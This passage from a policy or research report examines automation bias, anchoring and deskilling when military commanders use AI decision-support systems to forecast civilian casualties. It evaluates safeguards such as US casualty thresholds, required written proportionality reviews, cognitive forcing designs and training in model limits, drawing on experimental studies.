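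Romeo and Conti, however, cite three studies that found no general automation bias. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed the algorithm more readily when its advice matched their ethnic stereotypes. An officer who already regards a block as an enemy stronghold might likewise immediately accept a forecast of six deaths but send a forecast of twenty back for review. The software's advice would then reinforce a judgement the officer had already made.

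In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, although participants often acted on false alerts and missed errors that the software had not flagged. An army that removed its software to prevent automation bias would also lose the correct warnings.

### Why accurate systems get less checking

Automation bias can grow as a system improves. According to Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found in *Automation bias and verification complexity* that higher accuracy can increase users' trust and so make them less likely to evaluate the output critically. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly describes users as least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and they are near the end of a shift.

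Officers may stop checking a system's forecasts when errors are rare. In a hypothetical example, an officer checks thirty files a night. If the system gets one forecast in twenty badly wrong, the officer will find one or two errors each night and keep looking. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, the officer could check every file for a month without finding any, and would probably stop checking.

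The more accurate system may still do less harm. If officers catch half of the first system's errors and none of the second's, one in forty of the first system's forecasts is an uncaught error, compared with one in a thousand of the second's. More automation bias therefore need not mean more civilian deaths. The danger is that conditions change, for instance when refugees fill a district that was half empty in the data, and the system starts making many errors after its users have stopped looking for them.

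An important weakness of Lyell and Coiera's review is that few of the studies it covered tested whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Its findings on workload also conflict with older work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, but Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically when the system's answer was hard to verify. In the prescribing experiment, interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference to automation bias.

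An officer who has to clear thirty files before midnight would have more time for each if the number were cut to ten. But even with more time, a casualty forecast is hard to verify, because somebody has to find out who is in the building.

### The pull of the first number

Time seems to matter more for anchoring. Romeo and Conti report that Cao and colleagues varied how long people could study a problem before seeing an AI's suggestion, and how long they had to decide afterwards. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time to decide. Having longer to study the problem first made them trust their own judgement. People also resisted the AI more in tasks that required reasoning, such as spatial puzzles, even under time pressure.

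A person's own first answer can also become an anchor. In medical experiments that Romeo and Conti describe, doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis sometimes stuck to their own when the two differed. A commander who guesses from experience that six people will die could be just as slow to raise that estimate towards fifteen as one who got the figure of six from an AI.

First impressions of the system itself have a similar effect. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw an AI's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Two officers using the same software might trust it differently for months, depending on how well it performed in their first week of using it.

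### Casualty thresholds in US practice

A casualty threshold could also work as an anchor, and the commander knows it before any forecast arrives. In US practice, a strike above the threshold could need approval from someone as senior as the defence secretary or the president. The threshold was never meant to be a legal limit, and a strike can still be excessive below it or lawful above it.

Sources disagree about when the US began using casualty thresholds. It had used numerical limits for years before 2011, the date some sources give, which is roughly when the term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" took hold. Defense Daily traces the limits to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when US operators of an armed drone saw the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people nearby might be civilians.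 Peter Gersten, the Air Force officer who ran the drone cell, was sure they were bodyguards, but Omar drove away.

Gersten recalls that US Central Command, which was running the war, held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance. If the limit had been six, the general could have gone ahead with four possible civilians without an argument. On this account, the thresholds were meant to spare commanders arguments with their lawyers as well as to refer difficult cases to a higher level. This is one participant's recollection, and Gersten plainly resented the lawyers' role.

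During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 expected civilian deaths. Adams (2017) gives the same figure for Iraq and a limit of one for Afghanistan in 2009. Under President Obama, the limit was zero for most targets much of the time. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (April 2016) reported a greater tolerance for civilian deaths in the campaign against Islamic State, although Defense Daily dates the relaxation of the zero limit to the end of 2016.

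A threshold might anchor judgement. The strike on the apartment block needs a general's approval if the limit is five, but not if it is ten. After reviewing a few hundred files, an officer may start to read "below ten" as "acceptable", although the threshold only determines who must approve the strike. This is a plausible extension of the laboratory work on anchoring, but the history of the thresholds does not test it.

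A superior who approved a strike did not always weigh it again either. Gersten remembers waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to exceed the limit, and says that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100", telling Gersten to do what seemed best. Gersten may have called only about strong cases, but if not, the need for approval added little scrutiny.

A threshold for expected civilian deaths also depends entirely on the forecast. In March 2017, a US strike on two snipers in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The commander who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused it if he had known. No limit on expected civilian deaths could have stopped the strike, because its planners did not expect any.

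The Pentagon removed the thresholds from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them effective or useful. Some advocates for civilians regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that the thresholds forced a conversation about how many casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars cited strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. Lower limits could have this effect without any anchoring, because they also block or delay strikes.

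The US military could look for anchoring in its old strike files. If thresholds influenced the forecasts, many should fall just below the limit. However, the same pattern could appear if planners switched from a large bomb to a small one to get under the limit, as the duty of precaution requires. Researchers would need the drafts as well as the final forecasts to tell which explanation is right.

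### Distrusting the adviser

A person can be averse to AI advice and still rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but followed it anyway. Officers who say they distrust a system may still rely on it, so asking them is not enough to establish whether they do.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, some participants doubted that a robot could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others thought a robot might be useful for intelligence but not for advice. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

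People may therefore resist a system that labels a strike "proportionate" but readily accept its forecast of six deaths. That would be a reasonable division of labour if the forecast were sound. If the true number were fifteen, the commander would weigh the wrong number of deaths and still feel independent of the machine.

### What happens to skill

Evidence on offloading suggests that people check less when software can do it for them. In one prescribing experiment, participants looked up fewer drug references when they had decision support, and those who checked less made more errors when the software was wrong. This effect can appear within a single session, while deskilling takes longer. The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera.

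*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

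*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the study was not randomised, so seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

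| Doctors | Found a growth before AI | Found a growth unaided, after using AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below one means the doctors became less likely to find something. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp more often while the AI was on, in 39.5% of examinations, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they had neither gained nor lost skill after it was removed.

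The two results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The intervals for experienced doctors overlap, so a modest decline would fit both. The studies also measured different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish centres still used it routinely and the researchers looked at examinations done without it. A headquarters that uses its system every day and loses it for one night resembles the Polish case more closely. The Polish doctors may have kept their skill but become so used to the AI's highlights that they paid less attention without them.

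Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to people who have never worked without AI. An analyst who joins next year may never learn to estimate the deaths from a strike without it. For armies, that may become a bigger problem than experienced analysts losing the skill.

### From experiments to commanders

Most of these experiments tested people deciding alone, but commanders work with analysts and a legal adviser. A team can catch more errors if its members look at different evidence. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all start from the same on-screen estimate of six deaths, an out-of-date population table behind it can mislead all three, and their agreement will seem to confirm the estimate.

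Legal responsibility may not make commanders more careful than laboratory volunteers. In an experiment on hiring that Romeo and Conti describe, Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked an AI's recommendations. A possible war crimes investigation is a much stronger incentive than an experimenter's instructions, but it is also a remote prospect for an officer with twenty-nine other files to review.

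The findings apply most directly to the facts behind a proportionality judgement. Researchers can identify errors caused by wrong advice when the facts can be checked, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer or, sometimes, how many people a strike killed. The proportionality judgement itself has no benchmark, so researchers can measure how much an AI system changes it but cannot tell whether the change is an error.

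Holbrook and colleagues measured how a machine influenced decisions to kill in a simulation, but they asked participants to identify targets, not to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The survey in *Unreliable Protection* measured how academics and officers weighed the two, but the respondents had no AI adviser.

An experiment could combine the two by giving officers the apartment block file with a first forecast of either six or twenty deaths. All the officers would then see the same later evidence and answer separately how many people they expected to die and whether the strike should go ahead. If the first forecast changed only the expected deaths, better information and more time might be enough to correct its effect. If officers who expected the same number of deaths still reached different verdicts depending on their first forecast, the software would be influencing the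 weighing itself.

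## Required qualitative review

A required qualitative review would prevent any strike from going ahead until a person had stated in words the expected civilian harm, the expected military advantage and why the harm is or is not excessive. This is meant to ensure that somebody weighs a decision-support system's forecast before anyone bases an order on it.

The word "why" matters most in this definition. An officer who writes "six expected deaths, two days of disruption, proportionate" has stated the harm, the advantage and a verdict, but no reason for the verdict.

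### What does not count as a review

Targeting staff already carry out several checks that look similar to a qualitative review. One is the approval click, which shows only that somebody agreed. An officer with thirty files to clear before midnight could approve them all without thinking about anyone in the buildings.

A second check of the target's identity establishes whether the top floor of the apartment block houses a communications centre. That matters for distinction, but a strike on a genuine target can still be excessive. A legal adviser's signature shows that a lawyer considered the strike lawful, but not how the commander, who makes the decision, valued cutting enemy communications for two days.

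Automatic referral above a casualty threshold changes only who decides, and it depends on the forecast. If the threshold is ten and the forecast is six deaths, the decision stays with the local commander, even if the true figure is fifteen.

The commander who makes the decision also has to produce the reasons for it. If a staff officer drafts them and the commander only signs, the review is little different from clicking to approve. The commander could, however, dictate the reasons in a few sentences.

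### Fixed points in the targeting cycle

One proposal from legal scholarship is to add points of deliberation to the targeting cycle, where staff must stop and take time to make a legal decision. They would reason by analogy with past cases instead of checking a number against a limit. The more serious the possible harm, the longer the pause would be, so a strike on an occupied apartment block would wait longer than one on a radar in the desert. These pauses would slow targeting, and speed is one of the main reasons for buying decision-support systems.

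Under the proposal, proportionality is the last safeguard, which staff assess only if they still expect civilian harm after taking all feasible precautions. The main review would therefore fall in phase 4 of the six-phase cycle, when the commander approves targets.

A single review at that stage would come late, however, because the system has already proposed a target, a weapon and an hour, and the commander may never hear about the alternatives. A review at the end of phase 2 would let staff question the target's value before anyone has seen a casualty forecast. Another in phase 3 would make them discuss precautions while the weapon is still easy to change. In phase 5, the crew would only need to check briefly whether anything had changed since approval. In phase 6, analysts would compare what the reviewers expected with what happened, giving later reviewers past cases to reason from.

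An army that adopted this proposal would still have to decide who takes part in the review, what questions they must answer and how many times the process should stop for review. If officers have to justify the same strike five times, they will probably copy their earlier justifications.

### The apartment block, question by question

The system has recommended striking the apartment block with a single guided bomb at two in the morning and forecast six civilian deaths. Suppose the commander has to answer six questions before approving the strike.

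**What would the strike achieve?** The staff say it would cut off the enemy's units for about two days. When the commander asks how they know, the intelligence officer explains that the estimate depends on the enemy having no spare transmitter nearby, which nobody has checked. The operations officer adds that disrupting the enemy's communications for two days would be worth much less because their own side plans no attack in the district this week.

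**Who is in the building, and how do we know?** The forecast assumes that 24 people are within the area the bomb affects. An analyst checks the date of the population table and finds that it predates the fighting that drove families into the district. The analyst then searches the message log and finds the aid agency's report about the block. With 60 people instead of 24, the same method gives 15 deaths. That is above the threshold of 10, so the file has to go to a general.

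**What does the forecast leave out?** It omits the people who would be injured or made homeless, and the rumoured fuel in the basement. The analyst puts the chance that the rumour is true at one in five. If a fuel fire would raise the number of deaths from fifteen to forty, the average is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20. The actual number would be about fifteen or about forty, so the commander needs to know both figures.

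**What could we do to reduce the harm?** At two in the morning, nearly all residents will be at home. Staff could watch the entrance for an evening to check how many people live there, or jam the transmitter instead of bombing it. If jamming is feasible and would achieve the same effect, the duty of precaution rules out the bomb, and staff don't need to make a proportionality judgement about it.

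**Why is the remaining harm excessive, or not?** If jamming is impossible, the commander has to explain how the expected civilian harm compares with the military advantage. The commander might answer, "Fifteen deaths, with a one in five chance of forty, are too many for a disruption we have no plan to use. If our troops were crossing the river on Thursday and these units could shell them, I would decide differently."

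**What would change this decision?** The commander writes that the staff should bring the file back if the families leave or if the army schedules the river crossing.

In this version the review works well. It reveals an old table, an unchecked assumption about the transmitter and an overstated advantage. But most of these discoveries depended on someone already having the information. If the aid agency had called a different headquarters, the commander would have answered the second question confidently and wrongly. If nobody had heard the rumour about the fuel, the third answer would have omitted it too.

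None of the questions could establish that the fifth answer was right, either. Given how widely experts disagree, another commander may well accept the fifteen deaths and explain why just as clearly. The review would give a superior or an investigator the commander's reasoning, which they could then challenge, and an army could reasonably want that even if its commanders still disagreed.

### Judging before or after seeing the estimate

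In this example, the commander saw the forecast of six before answering. To reduce anchoring and automation bias, the review could instead require the commander to answer before seeing the forecast.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgement and push the person to think. The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

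In the first forcing design, participants answered, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The results below are for the task of choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
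|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong advice. The effect size was 0.36, so the gap between the designs was about a third of the typical spread between individuals. The effect on how often people answered correctly despite wrong advice was larger, at 0.66. People with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI's advice was wrong, and forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to that advice.

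Across all the meals, forcing made no difference to how many answers participants got right. They caught more of the AI's errors, so they presumably also rejected more of its good advice. In targeting, that could mean dismissing an accurate forecast of twenty deaths.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure decision time, though the waiting design adds half a minute to every choice. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, their success rate on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. For the others it rose from 3%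 to 6%, which could be chance.

A more recent experiment looks much more favourable. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People without AI got 33% right, those with ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who answered alone first and could then consult it got 67%. The difference between the two ChatGPT groups is about half the spread between individuals. People who answered first also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often, averaging 1.33 prompts each against 0.63.

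But ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this experiment, so it didn't test whether people who answer first would catch a bad forecast. It does show that answering first can make people more willing to use good advice, which would help with algorithm aversion. Participants could also choose whether to answer first, which a required review would not allow.

Other findings are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. According to *Who Does What?*, some researchers have found that forcing designs can make automation bias worse, and physicians can develop "alert fatigue". People who answer first may still defer to the machine. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even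 when they had initially disagreed with it strongly. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, most participants deferred to a robot that answered at random.

The order of questions probably matters most for things the software doesn't estimate better than people do. Few commanders can work out blast effects in their heads, and a poor first guess could anchor their later judgement. But they can say what the target is worth before they see how many people might die. Writing this down first will make it harder for them to inflate the advantage later to make a large number of deaths look acceptable. Neither the meal experiment nor the puzzle experiment tested the effect of valuing the benefit before seeing the harm. Participants choosing a replacement ingredient had to balance carbohydrate against flavour, but they never had to value one before seeing the other.

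### Second reviewers, set questions, ranges and critics

A second reviewer could catch what the first overlooks if the two work separately. Breast screening is a partial comparison because two people often read each scan. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader saw an opinion from either an AI or a person. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. People may find it easier to contradict software than a colleague, and in a headquarters the colleague may be the reviewer's commanding officer.

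Final accuracy was nevertheless lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms. Disagreement also takes time to resolve. The same paper describes a trial in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The programme found as many cancers, but the number of cases that needed arbitration rose by 38%. A headquarters with two reviewers would likewise need someone to settle disputes and a rule for what happens to the strike in the meantime.

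There is only thin evidence that an army could rely on one very experienced reviewer to resist wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI marked a bulge that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. But the study had only nine readers, and in the mammogram experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, wrong AI advice badly misled even highly experienced radiologists.

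Reviewers can answer in free text or work through set questions. Free text lets an officer mention details the form's designer didn't anticipate, such as washing lines on the balconies, but also leave out whatever is awkward. Set questions make such omissions visible, because an empty box under "Who is in the building?" is hard to overlook. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection, combined with explanations from the AI, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But long forms can be disruptive, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance and trust. A short list of set questions followed by a free-text paragraph on why the harm is or is not excessive seems a sensible compromise.

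Designers could also have the system show a range of deaths instead of one figure, so that staff don't treat a forecast as a measurement. A range of six to fifteen would immediately prompt staff to ask why the two ends differ. But if the system calculated its range from the old population table, it might show four to eight, and the narrow range would make staff more confident in a wrong forecast. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, telling people how confident the AI was worked no better than an explanation alone. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Staff can easily check that a quarter of 24 is six, but they would need an evening of surveillance to check who sleeps in the building.

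An assigned critic argues against the recommendation, so nobody has to volunteer to dissent. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) mentions a related design, in which software presents evidence both for and against its own advice. A language model could do this for a strike file without being subject to career pressure, but it would draw on the same file as everyone else. A human critic could look beyond the file, for example by phoning the aid agency, but colleagues may soon stop listening if the critic is required to object to every strike.

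### When professionals are free to overrule an AI

Most of these experiments involved small tasks with correct answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger study, with professionals whose choices affected other people. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first had 528 people do sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose which person in a pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

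Some of the professionals had no AI. Others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

The professionals followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Their choices were no more profitable than those of colleagues without AI.

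| | Without AI | With the generic AI | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters: sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The last column may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers trained the AI on the same 528 people and did not test it on a separate group. The professionals ignored the AI often enough to lose most of its benefit, but they still adopted some of its prejudice, since those with the generic AI chose fewer Italians. The report is inconsistent about gender bias. Its summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, while a later chapter says that it reduced a bias against men.

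The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, interprets this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. In interviews, they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and that professionals need clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An officer who knows the general wants a target destroyed is in a similar position to a recruiter who knows what kind of person the firm likes to hire.

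The participants only had to select an applicant, not explain their choice, so their task was closer to an approval click than to a qualitative review. The experiment is good evidence that the freedom to disagree with an AI does not by itself improve decisions, but it did not test whether a written explanation would have helped.

### Green's objection

A required review might also do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and explanations often make them trust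 the advice more whether it is right or wrong.

On this account, the policies also legitimise systems that governments should have repaired or abandoned. Officials can promote an algorithm as better than human judgement and, when critics point to its errors, reply that a human checks every decision. If something goes wrong, the human takes the blame. Green cites the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

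A similar problem could arise in targeting. An army might know that its population tables are months out of date, but keep using them because a commander reviews every strike. If a strike then kills fifteen people instead of six, investigators will find a page signed by the commander accepting the forecast of six, with no mention of the people who failed to update the tables.

One reply is that Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. That criticism fits the casualty forecast well, but not the decision whether six deaths are too many, for which there is no benchmark. Reviewing that decision has a purpose even if the review never catches an error.

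A lending case study by HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, offers some support for required review. It describes human judgement as indispensable in ambiguous cases. This is a reason to involve people, but it does not show that they catch a system's errors when a rule requires them to check.

Green does not want to remove people either, and lists having them decide before they see the algorithm's advice among the promising ideas that need more testing. Green's main proposal would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval. An army could gather that evidence in exercises by planting errors in strike files and counting how many the reviewers find. Public approval would be much harder to get for a classified system.

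Green's objection is persuasive against any army that uses reviews to excuse poor data. An army with an old population table should replace it or, if it can't, stop relying on it. The objection is weaker against using a review to make a person weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which commanders would have to do even with a perfect forecast.

### How reviews go wrong

Stock phrases are the most predictable problem. "Expected harm is not excessive given the high value of the target" would fit almost any strike, and an officer can paste it into hundreds of files. Auditors could search for repeated wording, but this has become a weak test because a language model can rewrite the same empty sentence as thirty different paragraphs in less than a minute. It would be better to require details specific to the strike, such as the source of the resident count and the fact that would reverse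 the decision. A model could supply those from the file too, so a superior would occasionally have to ask the commander to explain the decision without notes.

Commanders may also write their reasons after they have made up their minds. Software can keep the approval button locked until the text is complete, but it cannot detect when the commander decided. According to the theory behind *Thinking Twice*, people who notice a conflict between their first answer and new information may reconsider, or they may put the same mental effort into defending their first answer, and either can produce a long and careful justification.

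A commander might sincerely write that the forecast played a minor part when in fact it was decisive. In the Joint Research Centre's study, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not. Gaudeul and colleagues take this as a sign that people have little insight into their own decisions. Investigators should therefore treat a written review as the commander's case for the strike, which they can test against the facts, and be cautious about using it as a record of how the commander decided.

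Faulty data that everyone shares is the hardest problem to notice from inside a headquarters. If two reviewers each missed half the mistakes in a file, and did so independently, together they would miss only a quarter. But if the mistake were in a population table they both trust, the second reviewer would miss it too.

An army could reduce this risk by giving the second reviewer different material, such as raw drone footage, messages from aid agencies or a call with somebody who knows the district. It could also require every review to cite at least one source that the system did not use. When that is impossible, the reviewer should have to state that the count of residents comes from a single table. The planners of the 2017 Mosul strike expected no civilian deaths, and a review based on the same intelligence would probably have repeated that expectation. A reviewer could have corrected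 it only with another source of information about who was in the building.

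## Training in the limits of models

The questions in a qualitative review only help a commander who knows where a forecast is likely to be wrong. Asking who is in the building does little good if the commander assumes the system has already counted the occupants. Training is meant to correct assumptions like this before commanders have to decide on a real strike.

### Four kinds of training

General AI education covers how models learn from data, why their high-confidence outputs can be wrong, and why people tend to defer to them. After such a course, the commander with the apartment block file would know that the forecast of six deaths is only an estimate. But the commander wouldn't know whether to doubt the number of residents, the weapon's effects or the target itself, and might approve the strike with only a vague unease.

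A briefing on a particular system's known failures is more useful here. The commander would learn that the number of residents comes from a night-time population table that nobody updates when families flee into a district, and that the forecast leaves out stored fuel. The commander would naturally then ask how old the table is. However, a briefing can only cover failures that somebody has already found.

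Failure drills aim to build a habit of checking by having staff practise on realistic files, some of which contain planted errors. For example, after the commander approves a strike, the instructor reveals that 60 people were in the area, not 24, and that an aid agency's message about them was already in the log.

Comparison with past cases is the only one of the four that trains the weighing itself. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality judgements to numerical computations and sideline legal reasoning. Dorsey recommends teaching commanders to reason by analogy with earlier strikes instead of from numerical thresholds, and to compare the harm that staff expected with what happened. For the apartment block, an instructor might offer two invented precedents, one in which a strike cut off units that were shelling a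 river crossing, and another in which it put a headquarters out of action in a district where nobody was fighting. The commander would have to say which precedent a strike on the block resembles, and whether the difference justifies fifteen deaths.

None of these courses would help commanders consider options they never see. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that presents a single "best" target after filtering out competing hypotheses. A sceptical commander may trust that target less but still can't choose an alternative that the software has discarded. The article proposes that doctrine specify where systems must show alternatives and uncertainty, even if that slows them down.

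### When a little knowledge goes with more reliance

General AI education is the easiest kind to provide, but some evidence suggests that a small amount could backfire. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

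In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured how familiar participants were with AI from the news and from friends, how much they knew about it, and how much experience they had with it, then combined these measures into an index of AI background. The table shows a statistical model's predictions of how likely participants were to switch their answer after AI advice, holding their other characteristics constant.

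| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background switched more often than people with none, while those with the most switched least. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners learn just enough to become overconfident. The rise is steepest for familiarity, which mostly means having heard about AI, and an hour's lecture might give an officer about that much familiarity.

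The fall at the top is less certain than it looks in the table. The 16% for the combined index applies to a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. Putting a score of 0.86 into the researchers' equation gives roughly 19%, barely below the 20% for people with no background. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts.

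Switching can also be the right choice, because an adviser is partly there to correct wrong answers. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from participants who did poorly in the practice rounds. Horowitz and Kahn compared these participants' switches from wrong to right answers with their switches from right to wrong. The share that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowledge may therefore help people choose when to follow advice, even where it barely changes how often they follow it.

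But nobody assigned participants to learn about AI. People who follow AI news may differ from those who don't in many other ways, such as how much they enjoy new technology, and the model cannot adjust for all of them. The results don't show that a short course would increase automation bias, but they are a reason to test one before making it compulsory.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

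| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human mattered little to the cadets. Training in the limits of models should produce officers who respond to test results in this way.

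The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the table covers 516 trials for the cadets, which is about how many easy rounds with AI advice they had in total (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 44% with AI advice ≈ 519). The civilians' 1,592 trials fit the same calculation. The percentages therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already correct, and keeping that answer isn't rejecting advice. If so, we can learn little about algorithm aversion in either group from the similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1%.

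Because of the same calculation, the rates for following wrong advice are shares of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the trials with wrong advice separately. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of these trials and civilians in 18.2%, a large gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

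It is much less clear that training caused the difference. Nobody assigned young people at random to West Point or an ordinary university. The academy selects its students, and those who apply may already be more careful or less inclined to defer to a machine. Cadets who expect to command soldiers may also take a military task more seriously than members of a survey panel. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused it.

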